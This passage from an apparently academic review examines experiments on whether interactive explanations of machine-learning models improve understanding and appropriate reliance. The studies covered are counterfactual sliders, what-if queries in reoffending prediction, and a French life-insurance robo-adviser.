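Researchers studying teaching materials faced the same problem before machine-learning explanations became common. *Animation* (2002), a review of research comparing moving and still graphics, found that where animation seemed to teach better, the comparisons were unequal because the animated versions conveyed more information or let learners interact.

The bar chart partly tests how much the missing facts mattered, because it showed static users how much each attribute contributed to an applicant's score. Interactive users without the chart had to work this out themselves. If static users did worse only because they didn't know the weights, the chart should have removed most of their disadvantage, but it reduced it only from 1.76 answers to 1.53. Interactive users with the chart could also examine many more applicants, and they spent over four minutes longer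 on the task. Either difference could explain their remaining advantage.

Psychologists have a stricter way to separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of the information in them. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis studied people learning to sort objects into categories. Some participants chose which examples to see, and each "yoked" participant saw the exact sequence that one of them had chosen. How well people learned depended on whether they chose or received the examples and on the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated an advantage for active learners in a similar task.

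Choosing examples might help even when a yoked viewer sees the same ones, because the chooser knows what question each example was meant to answer. But a chooser who never thinks of the right hypothesis may never produce the evidence for it. To apply this method to admissions, researchers would record every change an interactive user made and replay the recording to a static user. Cheng and colleagues had no group that watched replays, so their result supports giving people adjustable inputs but doesn't establish that adjusting them is what helps.

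### Counterfactuals with adjustable settings

Kölmel and colleagues tried to give the groups equal information by letting every participant request as many counterfactuals as they wanted. The groups differed in who controlled the settings of the program that generated the counterfactuals.

The data for the abstract classifier deliberately had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't use what they already knew to guess the rule. This extends the idea behind the unnamed attributes in the admissions quiz to the whole task. The researchers used random numbers to create 10,000 data points, each with five numerical features, A to E, and an outcome F that was either 0 or 1. They calculated F from A, B and C by addition and subtraction, with some noise. D and E depended on each other but had no influence on F. A random forest, the same type of model as in the lending study by Chromik and colleagues,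 learned to predict F.

Participants had 30 minutes to find out how the features depended on one another. They could open any of ten data points, all with a predicted outcome of 0, and click a button to get ten counterfactuals with a prediction of 1. They could click again for ten more as often as they liked. In each counterfactual, a dash marked every feature that stayed the same.

To find counterfactuals, the program generated many candidates, altered and recombined them, and kept those with the lowest total loss:

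loss = penalty + Σ wᵢ · |new value of i − original value of i| ÷ range of i

The penalty is 0 if the prediction has changed and 100 if it hasn't, so the program searches first for candidates that change the prediction and then for the ones among them closest to the original. The sum runs over the features, and each weight wᵢ sets how much a change in one feature adds to it. A ranges from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20. With both weights at 1, moving A by 10 adds 0.1 and moving B by 10 adds 0.5. If a user lowers B's weight to 0.2, both changes add 0.1, so B will change more often in the counterfactuals on the screen.

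In the fixed group, every weight stayed at 1. In the system-randomised group, the program drew new weights at each click and gave each feature a 15% chance of being excluded, which meant the feature couldn't change. These participants could see the sliders but not move them. In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with the sliders and could exclude any feature.

Kölmel and colleagues expected the system-randomised group to do best on understanding, confidence and satisfaction, because it would get varied explanations without having to configure them. They expected the user-controlled group to find the task most demanding.

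The 64 participants, who came to a laboratory in Karlsruhe, were students on technical or engineering courses, about half of them in computer science. Most knew something about AI but little or nothing about explanation methods. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded six others who had failed questions about counterfactuals and the application.

### Results with and without control

The ten-point test of objective understanding required participants to identify which features influenced F, what the model would predict for new data points, and which change would most likely reverse a prediction. Participants also rated their understanding of the application's algorithm and their confidence in their answer about which features mattered. NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, measured mental demand and frustration. The F statistic compares differences between groups with differences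 among people in the same group, and chance would normally produce values around 1 or below.

| Measure (average) | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled | F(2, 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | 0.23, not significant |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | 3.33, p < .05 |
| Confidence in the answer about features (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 0.64, not significant |
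| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.40, not significant |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 | 10.89, p < .01 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 | 15.25, p < .01 |

Control over the settings did not improve objective understanding, and the fixed group had a slightly higher average than the others. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, a true advantage over the fixed group is unlikely to exceed about 0.6 points, or around 0.4 standard deviations. That is half the gain in the admissions study, so sample size alone probably does not explain the different results.

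Kölmel and colleagues report their test inconsistently. They describe two questions about reversing a prediction, but the groups averaged between 2.33 and 2.45 correct answers, more than the maximum of two. They also describe three questions about predicting the outcome, each with two options, on which the groups averaged between 1.38 and 1.57. They most likely swapped the two question counts. Otherwise, participants did no better than guessing when predicting the model's output. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

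Users who controlled the sliders worked hardest and were the most frustrated. Users given random settings faced more mental demand than the fixed group but were no more frustrated, even though their explanations changed unpredictably from click to click. The frustration therefore seems to come more from operating the sliders than from interpreting varied counterfactuals.

The sliders may also have been confusing. In one passage, Kölmel and colleagues write that a higher slider value makes a feature less likely to change. In another, the highest value corresponds to a weight close to 0, which in their formula puts almost no penalty on changing the feature and so makes it more likely to change. If participants received the first description while the program followed the second, the sliders did the opposite of what participants were told. The frustration would then be easy to understand, and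 the lack of a benefit would be much weaker evidence about control in general.

### How equal was the information?

Kölmel and colleagues claim equal information for all three groups in their abstract, but only for the system-randomised and user-controlled groups in their list of contributions. The narrower claim is easier to defend because both groups could receive counterfactuals made with many different settings, while the fixed group always got the ones closest to the original point.

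User control also let participants test their guesses about the classifier. A participant who suspected that only A, B and C mattered could exclude all three and ask for counterfactuals. If D and E had no influence, changing them could not alter the classifier's output, so the program would return an error message. The fixed group could see that D and E rarely changed, but could not run this test.

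The groups also differed in how much they explored, although everyone had the same button. An exploration score, which adds the number of times a participant opened a data point to the number of sets they generated, averaged 62.55 in the fixed group, 98.62 in the system-randomised group and 124.14 in the user-controlled group (p < .001). The fixed group generated about one set each time they opened a point, which works out at roughly 30 sets per person. The other two groups generated over 70 per person.

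All of these differences gave the user-controlled group more facts than the fixed group, so they can't explain why control failed to help. Perhaps people learned nothing measurable from the extra facts because the fixed display already contained most of the answer. A program that looks for the smallest change gains nothing by altering a feature without influence, so the dashes under D and E hinted at the rule almost from the start.

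Changing the settings could even have hidden that clue. When the weight of D is close to 0, the formula barely penalizes changes to D, so the program is unlikely to reverse a random change to it. D could then appear among the changes in a counterfactual without having contributed to the new prediction. Participants who saw such cases would have had to work out that the change was irrelevant. Kölmel and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but their formula implies that more varied counterfactuals were not always more informative.

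People with control excluded features in 33% of the possible cases, compared with 14% under random settings (p = .034). The researchers interpret this as trying to simplify the task. It could equally reflect careful testing, since excluding a feature is the best way to find out whether the model works without it. The logs don't include the reasons for the exclusions. Participants with control also spent less time on each data point, averaging 52 seconds compared with 114 under random settings and 65 under fixed ones.

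A yoked group would have been a better comparison for the user-controlled group than the system-randomised one. The system chose settings at random, whereas a person may choose each setting based on what she has just seen. In a yoked group, each participant would have seen the settings and counterfactuals of one user-controlled participant, without being able to change them. Any difference in scores would then have come from having control.

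### Less control and higher self-ratings

The fixed group rated their understanding 1.22 points higher than the user-controlled group but did about equally well on the test. One would expect the opposite if control inflated confidence, for example through the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of explanatory depth because they saw less of the system's complexity. This is possible, but the scores don't establish it. To call a self-rating an illusion, we would need a standard for how high it should have been, and a 4.27 on an agreement scale can't be compared directly with 7.73 points on a test. The people with control might just as well have underrated themselves because the task was frustrating.

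The question was also ambiguous. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", where "algorithm" could mean the model that predicted F or the program that generated the counterfactuals. The user-controlled group's application also included weights and exclusions, which the fixed group's did not. The user-controlled group may have rated their understanding lower because they had more to understand, and that would be an accurate judgement.

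The confidence question avoids this ambiguity because it concerned one specific answer about which features influenced F. The groups did not differ significantly on it, though the fixed group's average was again the highest. The difference in self-reported understanding was only just significant, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers tested. It is reasonable evidence that control does not always raise confidence, but weaker evidence that control lowers it. It also does not show what easier or more enjoyable controls would do.

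Interactive users in the admissions study also rated their understanding higher than static users did, but they scored higher on the quiz too. Neither experiment therefore showed what critics of interactive explanations worry about most, which is confidence rising without understanding.

### Changing the applicant or changing the explanation

Kölmel and colleagues say the sliders in the admissions interface set the weights in a display of feature importance, but according to Cheng and colleagues, users changed the applicants' attributes. When a user changes an attribute, the model returns a new prediction. Changing a weight in the counterfactual program alters which examples appear, and the user still has to work out what they imply about the model. The two experiments' results are therefore compatible. Direct what-if queries may teach people a lot, while control over an explanation's settings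 mostly gives them another tool to learn.

The tasks differed too. The admissions model had fifteen attributes, and people learned very little from its static version, which left room for improvement. The abstract model had five features, and people scored above 7 out of 10 with even its simplest version. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may have been too simple for control to show a benefit. They also gave everyone 30 minutes, whereas the admissions participants stopped when they liked, and those with adjustable inputs chose to stay longer. If the main benefit of interaction is that people keep studying the model, fixing the time would remove it.

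Some evidence supports the idea that extra facts matter more than who picks them. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2023 loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better than people who had only one. But they also cite a 2025 experiment by Suffian and colleagues that suggests interaction itself helps, since counterfactuals that responded to users' feedback led to better understanding, satisfaction and trust than those that did not.

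The experiment with the abstract classifier had no static group, so it cannot show whether interaction is better than none. Even the fixed group chose which data points to open and could ask for new counterfactuals, so its version was an example of "select". The experiment compared "select" with and without added control over the settings.

It also measured neither trust nor reliance, and participants had no decisions to make. Unlike the loan officer with a letter in his file, they could not have caught an error by the model, because nobody can know from experience that F should have been 1. Removing that knowledge made the test of understanding cleaner, but it also removed the main way users come to doubt a model for good reason. Experiments on reoffending restore some of that knowledge, and they let participants change a defendant's details and then make their own prediction.

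## Changing a defendant's details in a reoffending model

In the admissions experiment, what-if queries taught people a good deal about the model, but participants didn't have to use the model to make decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let people use what-if queries while predicting whether real defendants would reoffend. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended, so they could compare how often participants agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

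### Two tasks on reoffending and one on professions

In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release by being arrested again or failing to appear in court. The data came from the US Department of Justice and covered 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants saw the same seven features as the model: gender, age, race, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear. Liu and colleagues included gender and race to see how people would use them, but say that a model in real use should leave them out.

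The COMPAS task used records of 7,214 defendants, a dataset that became well known through a ProPublica article on machine bias. Participants again used seven features, including sex, age, race and number of prior crimes, to predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

In the biography task, participants read a short online biography from a dataset of 205,360 and guessed whether the person described was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues added the task because ordinary people have better intuitions about professions than about reoffending.

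All three models were linear, like the one in the admissions study. The tasks differed in how much information participants could use that the model lacked. In the reoffending tasks, participants had nothing like the loan officer's letter and could only compare the model's weights with their general beliefs about crime. In the biography task, participants could understand whole sentences, while the model used only which words appeared.

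### Older defendants in training, younger ones in the test

Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test cases then resemble the training data and are called in-distribution. Out-of-distribution cases differ systematically from the training data. To create some, Liu and colleagues trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on both younger and older defendants. For COMPAS, the cut-off was 26. For biographies, they trained the model on texts of at least 281 characters and used shorter ones as the out-of-distribution cases.

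The table shows how the models did on familiar (in-distribution) and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) cases, and how people did on the same cases without help. Guessing would score 50% on the reoffending tasks.

| Correct predictions | Familiar: model | Familiar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model | Unfamiliar: people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| COMPAS | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
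| Biographies | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues picked the cut-offs, and then the sample of test cases, to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy models usually lose when the population changes.

The split is close to the test of warranted trust implied by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because the model gets worse while the screen stays the same. A user who learns that the pretrial model is right about two thirds of the time would be badly misled about a 20-year-old defendant, for whom it does little better than chance. A user whose trust is warranted should follow the model less in that case.

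What-if queries may not help her do so. She can drag the age slider from 40 to 20 and see whether the prediction changes, but the answer comes from the same model, whose training data included no one that young. The slider shows her what the model predicts for young defendants, but not whether they actually break the terms of their release.

### Practice examples and six kinds of help

Each participant completed a training phase and then predicted the outcomes of 20 new cases, half of them unfamiliar. For the training, the researchers chose examples that illustrated the model's important features, six in the reoffending tasks and five in the biography task. Participants made a prediction for each example and then saw the true answer. They also took a short quiz in which they picked one feature that had pushed the model towards its prediction and one that had pushed it away.

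With static help, participants saw the model's prediction, and colours showed which direction each feature pushed it. In the biography task, only the ten most important words were coloured. Interactive help added a table of the model's weights and an editable copy of the defendant's profile, with a slider for age and a drop-down list for race. In the biography task, interactive help let participants delete any word and see whether the predicted profession changed. Participants with interactive help could therefore learn more facts than those with static help.

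Liu and colleagues varied the help in training and in the test separately. One group had no help in training or the test and saw only two practice examples. Two groups had static training, followed by either no help or static help in the test. Three had interactive training, followed by no help, static help or interactive help in the test. Each group had 216 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, for a total of 1,296 per task and 3,888 overall.

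In a pilot study with 15 students, some ignored the controls unless prompted, and others played with them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video demonstration and a reminder that counted how often participants had used the controls. In the main experiment, people in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

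### Little effect on accuracy

Liu's doctoral dissertation, which reprints the experiment, gives each group's accuracy relative to the model's on the same cases. A figure of −6.2 means participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often than the model.

| Help in training / in the test | Pretrial, familiar | Pretrial, unfamiliar | Biographies, familiar | Biographies, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
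| None / none | −7.5 | +0.9 | −20.6 | −8.2 |
| Static / none | −5.4 | −2.0 | −19.6 | −9.8 |
| Static / static | −6.2 | +0.2 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Interactive / none | −6.7 | +1.3 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Interactive / static | −5.3 | +1.2 | −11.2 | −5.0 |
| Interactive / interactive | −6.3 | −0.1 | −11.5 | −4.0 |

On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model would have alone. On unfamiliar pretrial cases, people roughly matched the model, but mainly because it did worse on those cases. People without help also did worse on them than on familiar ones.

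The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy in either reoffending task. In the pretrial task, participants with interactive help throughout scored almost exactly the same as those with static help throughout. Liu and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect small effects, and a rough calculation suggests that interactive help is unlikely to have a true advantage over static help of more than about three percentage points in the pretrial task.

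In the biography task, seeing the model's prediction and a static explanation during the test cut participants' disadvantage on familiar cases by about half. Interactive explanations were no better, and their averages were slightly worse.

In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who had interactive training did best on unfamiliar pretrial cases when they had no help in the test, but this advantage disappeared when they kept the controls. Liu and colleagues suggest that using the controls while making decisions might do harm. But the differences between the groups on these cases could easily be due to chance (p = .184).

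### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

Liu's dissertation also gives the share of pretrial cases in which each group's answer matched the model's. Combined with the accuracy figures, this is enough to work out how often people agreed with right and with wrong predictions. A defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, so whenever a participant and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. It follows that:

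disagreements the participant gets right + disagreements the participant gets wrong = all disagreements

disagreements the participant gets right − disagreements the participant gets wrong = participant's accuracy − model's accuracy

On familiar cases, people with interactive help throughout disagreed with the model 12.1% of the time and were 6.3 points less accurate than the model. They must therefore have been right to disagree in 2.9% of cases and wrong to disagree in 9.2%. The model was wrong in 32.8% of familiar cases, so these participants agreed with about 91% of its errors. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, to within about a percentage point.

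| Help in training / in the test | Familiar: agreed when model right | Familiar: agreed when model wrong | Unfamiliar: agreed when model right | Unfamiliar: agreed when model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 78% | 78% | 75% | 66% |
| Static / none | 84% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Static / static | 85% | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| Interactive / none | 83% | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| Interactive / static | 86% | 88% | 81% | 73% |
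| Interactive / interactive | 86% | 91% | 81% | 76% |

People who had the controls throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. This contradicts the researchers' expectation that interaction would reduce overreliance. But the difference from the group that had static help throughout was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that interaction made overreliance worse. On familiar cases, people who had the controls throughout agreed with the model significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right (p < .05).

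Much of what Liu and colleagues call "overtrust", meaning agreement with the model's wrong predictions, has nothing to do with trust. The group without help never saw the model's predictions and still matched 78% of its errors on familiar cases. People and model worked from the same seven features, so they often made the same mistakes. Both would be wrong about a defendant with a clean record who then skips his court date. Participants also gave only one answer per case, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from this experiment.

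Agreement with the pretrial model fell in every group on the unfamiliar cases, where the defendants were under 25. Liu and colleagues think people seem to have recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell, from 78.3% to 70.9%, in the group without help, who had never seen the model's predictions and so can't have been reacting to their quality. Their own judgements had less in common with the model's when the defendants were young.

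A better measure of the model's influence is how much more often people agreed with it when they had help during the test, compared with people who had the same training but no help. Static help raised agreement by 2.4 points on familiar cases and 4.1 on unfamiliar ones, while interactive help raised it by 3.8 and 5.4 points. These differences are small, and agreement had more room to rise on unfamiliar cases. Still, warranted trust should have reduced the model's influence where the model was barely better than guessing, and neither kind of help did that.

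The COMPAS results were broadly similar. In the biography task, people did agree with right predictions more often than wrong ones, by roughly 20 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on unfamiliar cases with some kinds of help. This probably reflects what participants could work out from the text. Compared with static help, interactive help did not significantly reduce their agreement with wrong predictions.

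### Higher ratings for the same help

After the test, participants said whether they had found the help useful. In both reoffending tasks, people with interactive help throughout were significantly more likely to call the help during the test useful than people with static help throughout (p < .001 in COMPAS). The interactive controls therefore improved people's opinion of the help in two tasks where the help did not measurably improve their accuracy. In the biography task, where the help was valuable, the kind of help made no significant difference to whether people called it useful (p = .6).

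In the COMPAS task, two groups had identical static help during the test, but one had trained with the interactive version. That group was more likely to call the static help useful (p < .001). Perhaps trying out changes in training had taught them to read the colours better, but if so, the benefit didn't show up in their predictions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction made an unfamiliar task seem easier. Someone might reasonably rate a tool as useful because it helps her think through a case, whether or not she trusts it. But a court that chose between the two versions by asking its staff would probably pick the interactive one, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that version would lead to better decisions.

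### Did interaction reinforce bias?

Liu and colleagues then looked for reasons interaction had not helped. They had asked participants in the reoffending tasks to name the three features that most influenced their own predictions. They compared the answers of participants who had used interactive help at any stage with those of participants who had only static help. In the pretrial task, interactive users named age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often (all p < .01). In the COMPAS task, they named race (p < .001) and sex (p < .05) more often and the degree of the charge less often (p < .05).

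The researchers conclude that people who used interactive explanations were less likely to identify the important features and more likely to fixate on demographic ones, which might reinforce existing biases. They call this part of the study exploratory and the evidence on bias preliminary. The two datasets don't support this conclusion equally well.

The researchers call a feature important if it correlates strongly with what defendants actually did. In the pretrial data, the top three features were earlier failures to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions. Interactive users named all three less often, though the difference was significant only for convictions. In COMPAS, the top three were prior crimes, age and race, so interactive users who named race more often were naming an important feature. The feature they neglected, the degree of the charge, was not in the top three. Liu and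 colleagues concede in a footnote that the attention to race may have been partly justified. That justification is only statistical and doesn't make race a proper basis for decisions about defendants.

The answers also don't show how well people understood the model. Participants said what had influenced their own predictions, and the researchers compared this with the real outcomes. Neither the participants' answers nor the outcomes show how much weight the model gave to a feature. The comparison between interactive and static groups also mixes the effect of interactivity with the effect of seeing the model's predictions during the test, because two of the three interactive groups saw them but only one of the two static groups did.

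Attention to age could even have been useful, because age separated the kinds of defendants the model was trained on from the kinds it wasn't. A participant who grew suspicious of predictions about very young defendants would have been right. But there is no sign in the agreement figures that interactive users did this.

The paper's introduction also states that interactive users made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI, but the results section reports that the difference was not statistically significant. That section compares people who had interactive help throughout with people who had it only in training. Both groups had therefore used the controls, and they differed in whether they could see the model's predictions during the test.

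In the pretrial task at least, there is no good evidence that interaction made people worse at choosing when to disagree with the model. By the calculation used for the agreement table, people with interactive help throughout were wrong in 60% of their disagreements, compared with 56% for those who had interactive help only in training and 58% for those with static help throughout. Across all the groups that had any help, the figure was 57% for interactive users and 59% for static users, a small difference in the opposite direction to the introduction's claim.

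Interaction could reinforce a belief through biased exploration. For example, a participant who already thinks that young men are dangerous might lower a defendant's age, see the prediction switch to "will violate", and become surer of her view without trying a change that might have counted against it. People tend to look for confirmation in this way, and the higher rates of naming age and race fit this explanation.

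These results fit a simpler explanation just as well. The interface had a slider for age and a list of options for race, and it printed the weight of every feature beside them. Participants may have paid more attention to age and race because the controls made them prominent, even if they had no strong opinion beforehand. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask about people's beliefs before the training, record which features they changed, and check whether they avoided changes that could have proved their beliefs wrong. Liu and colleagues report beliefs only from the final survey and do not analyse the changes people made.

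In the pilot study, some students overruled the model when its reasons clashed with their intuitions about crime. One considered drug offences minor, so he rejected the model's prediction that a defendant would break the terms of release. Another could not see why a violent offence should make a violation less likely. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful while they await trial. They do not connect the students' remarks with any use of the controls, and a static explanation that marked the same features could have provoked the same objections.

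## Conversational text in a life-insurance adviser

*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested two versions of a life-insurance adviser, one built to recommend suitable contracts and the other to recommend unsuitable ones. The researchers could therefore control when the advice was bad, whereas those in the reoffending experiment had to work with whatever mistakes their models made. They compared several ways of explaining the recommendation, including one that looked like a text-message conversation, although participants apparently couldn't ask it anything. Astrid Bertrand was also the first author of the review that divided interaction into select, mutate and dialogue.

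### The legal duty to give reasons

Life insurance in France is largely a way to save. Customers pay into a contract that can split the money between a euro fund, whose capital the insurer guarantees, and riskier investments that may earn more. A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about their finances and goals, then automatically recommends a contract or portfolio.

Articles L. 521-4 and L. 522-5 of the French insurance code require sellers to justify such a recommendation. As Bertrand summarises the duty in *Towards Informed Decision-making*, an early plan for the experiment, the seller must set out the customer's needs, recommend a contract consistent with them, and explain why it is appropriate. The duty is meant to protect customers from investments that are too risky for them or earn too little, according to ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors*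 (2023). ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, ran the study with the university Télécom Paris and found that the reasons robo-advisers give are sometimes unclear or too generic to reflect the particular customer's situation.

In *Quel degré de contrôle*, a talk on the project, Bertrand (2023) identified three aims behind the law. Customers should understand the recommendation, they should trust it to the right degree, and sellers should bear more responsibility for their advice. An explanation could serve the last aim even if no customer read it, because it gives the supervisor a written record to check. The experiment tested only whether explanations achieve the first two aims.

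Customers have good reason to be careful. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many robo-advisers, particularly those linked to large financial institutions, earn money from their own group's products as well as from fees. Such a seller benefits from explanations that make customers comfortable with whatever it recommends. *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) questions the common assumption among policymakers that more transparency will always raise trust and improve results for consumers.

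### How Robex gave good and bad advice

Participants told the simulated adviser, Robex, about their goal, financial knowledge, appetite for risk, the amount they wanted to invest and the assets they had already invested. Robex then summarised their profile and recommended one of five fictional contracts, which ranged from cautious to risky.

According to Bertrand's early plan, Robex used rules based on interviews with ACPR's inspectors and documents they supplied. Each question had a coefficient, which was used to score the answer for risk. Robex hadn't learned from past customers, so it wasn't a machine-learning model. But its explanations resembled feature importance, because they linked each of the customer's characteristics to the recommended level of risk. A customer who doesn't know the rule has the same difficulty judging the advice whether the rule came from experts or from data.

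The good version's rules aimed to find the right level of risk for each participant. The bad version recommended contracts that were too risky or too cautious for the person's needs and situation. For a saver who needs her money for a house deposit in three years and can't afford to lose any of it, the good version should recommend one of the more cautious of the five contracts, while the bad version might recommend the riskiest.

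Participants answered for themselves, so they knew more about their own plans and fears than a questionnaire could record. In principle, this put them in the same position as the loan officer with a letter in his file. But most were financial novices. The saver knows when she needs the money, but to reject the bad recommendation she also has to know that a risky contract could lose value by then.

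Interviews before the experiment, with five novice users and six supervisors who were experts in consumer protection, had already shown this problem. The supervisors focused on risk and found feature-based explanations a good fit for the legal duty. The users worried more about whether they could follow the explanation, and the interviews also showed that they lacked financial knowledge and engagement.

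### Four formats and one real control

The researchers recruited 256 people through Lucid, a paid online panel, and divided them into eight groups of 32. Four groups used the good version of Robex and four the bad version. Within each version, every group had a different format:

| Format | What participants saw | What they could change or ask |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The recommendation, with descriptions and definitions | Nothing |
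| Static graphic | A chart linking their characteristics to the level of risk | Nothing |
| Adjustable graphic | A similar chart | Some of their needs, such as the amount or the goal, to see how the advice changed |
| Conversational text | The same information in sentences, presented as a text-message conversation | Nothing that the published descriptions mention |

Only the adjustable graphic, an example of mutate, clearly gave users control over the explanation.

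Bertrand and her co-authors call the conversational format "dialogic", but it doesn't seem to have allowed any exchange. ACPR describes sentences laid out as messages, and neither its article nor Bertrand's talk mentions any way to reply. Going by those descriptions, the text was a static explanation written in a conversational style, so the results don't show what people gain from asking questions.

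Robex's conversational text and static graphic contained the same information, so if people trusted Robex more with the text, it can't be because the text told them more about the contract. Greater trust in a real chatbot than in a chart would be harder to interpret, because people may have learned something by asking about the points that puzzled them, or they may simply have liked being talked to.

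Still, the two formats differed in more than conversational style, since one was mostly text and the other mostly a chart. Bertrand acknowledged in her talk that the charts were more concise and sometimes hard to read. To isolate the effect of the conversational style, the experiment would have needed another group that read the same sentences as an ordinary paragraph.

### Trust in the wrong recommendations

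After reading the recommendation, participants indicated whether or not it seemed suited to their situation, which the researchers treated as accepting or rejecting the advice. Participants then answered test questions and rated their trust, engagement and mental effort. The researchers compared the formats, the good and bad versions, and the combinations of the two.

ACPR reports that the conversational text wrongly increased people's trust in the bad version's recommendations. Bertrand and colleagues also report that this format raised trust in Robex's advice, sometimes to the user's detriment. None of the formats significantly improved people's understanding of the recommendation or their ability to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

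This design comes close to the test implied by Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust, because it varies the adviser's real quality and the explanation separately. To illustrate the trust result with invented numbers, suppose that people without an explanation rated their trust at 5 for the good version and 4 for the bad one, and that conversational text raised both ratings by half a point. Trust would still be a point higher for the good version, so part of it would be warranted. The extra half point would be unwarranted, because it came from the presentation and was the same for both versions. ACPR's article doesn't give the averages needed to calculate the real figures.

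The trust questionnaire also makes the increase hard to interpret. Some of its six statements concerned competence, such as whether Robex was effective at recommending life insurance. Others concerned goodwill, such as whether Robex acted in the participant's best interest and wanted to understand her needs. Text that reads like messages from a helpful person could easily make a participant agree with the goodwill statements without changing her opinion of the contract. Bertrand suggested that people may have trusted the format because it was familiar or because they attributed human qualities to Robex. The second explanation fits the goodwill statements particularly well, but the experiment tested neither.

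*Agentic AI* summarises the study as showing that feature-based explanations sometimes raised trust without improving understanding. This is too broad, because Bertrand and colleagues attribute the increase only to the conversational format. The summary also says the research is about MiFID II, the EU's rules on investment services, and the General Data Protection Regulation. But the duty in the experiment comes from insurance law, and the researchers mention the data protection rules only as another area where their results might apply.

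The adjustable graphic was not reported to raise trust, even though it was the only format that gave users real control. If the formats do differ in their effect, a conversational manner may raise trust more than the ability to change inputs. But a significant increase for one format and not for another doesn't establish that the two differ, and ACPR's article reports no direct comparison. Bertrand's slides also mark results up to p = .07 as noteworthy, above the usual limit of .05, so at least some of the study's differences are borderline.

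### Did the explanations fail?

The experiment found no improvement in appropriate reliance, but this is only limited evidence against one because the groups were small. An explanation improves appropriate reliance when it widens the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice. With 32 people per group and acceptance somewhere near 50%, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect the effect of a single format only if it widened this gap by about 50 percentage points. Pooling all three formats against the control groups lowers this to around 40 points. The early plan called for 600 participants in only three groups, which would have made the experiment much more sensitive to differences between formats.

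So the explanations may have helped somewhat, but the study shows that any benefit was too small to detect with a few dozen people per group. This is already disappointing for a measure that the law requires for every customer.

The result on understanding has a different weakness. The three questions about the recommendation tested facts about the product: what share of the contract was in the euro fund, how risky the contract was on a scale from 1 to 5, and what is special about a euro fund. The graphic and the text mainly explained why Robex had chosen that product, so someone could learn exactly how her goal had affected the recommendation without scoring any higher. All groups, including those without explanations, saw definitions and a description of the contract. The researchers also asked about the reasons for the recommendation, for example which characteristic had counted most,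 but ACPR's article does not report those answers separately.

Participants understood the facts about bad recommendations less well than the facts about good ones. Perhaps many of them skimmed the page and answered based on what they expected. A cautious saver who assumes, without reading, that Robex has offered her something safe will be right about the risk in the good version and wrong in the bad one, where she most needs to notice it.

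In this experiment, people with less education understood the unsuitable recommendations less well than others did but were more likely to accept them. The law is supposed to protect such customers, who can't easily judge a contract for themselves.

Participants didn't choose a contract before seeing the recommendation, so the acceptance rates don't separate the adviser's influence from their own judgement, and RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. Participants also didn't invest any money, and a customer about to commit her savings would probably read more carefully. The higher trust in the conversational groups is therefore evidence of overtrust, but ACPR doesn't report greater overreliance in these groups.

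### Other studies of robo-advisers

A conversational format does not always raise trust. In *Differences in Investment Behavior*, Eichler and Schwab (2025) showed 165 people in the United States scenarios with a static robo-adviser, a conversational one or a human adviser. Trust did not differ significantly between them. This doesn't directly contradict the Robex result, because people who judge a described adviser may respond differently from people who have just given one their own financial details. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a chat format will have the same effect in another setting.

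An older experiment suggests another drawback of feature-based explanations. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people received investment advice over a series of simulated days, during which the adviser made an error. Afterwards, people who had seen feature-based explanations tended to reduce their use of the advice by 14.5% less. They reacted too little if the error was a fair sign of the adviser's quality, but their patience was reasonable if it was bad luck. On the last day, when the advice was no longer free, people who had seen a general explanation of how the adviser worked, or information about its performance, were willing to pay significantly more for it than people with no explanation. For feature-based explanations, the difference was borderline (p = .057).

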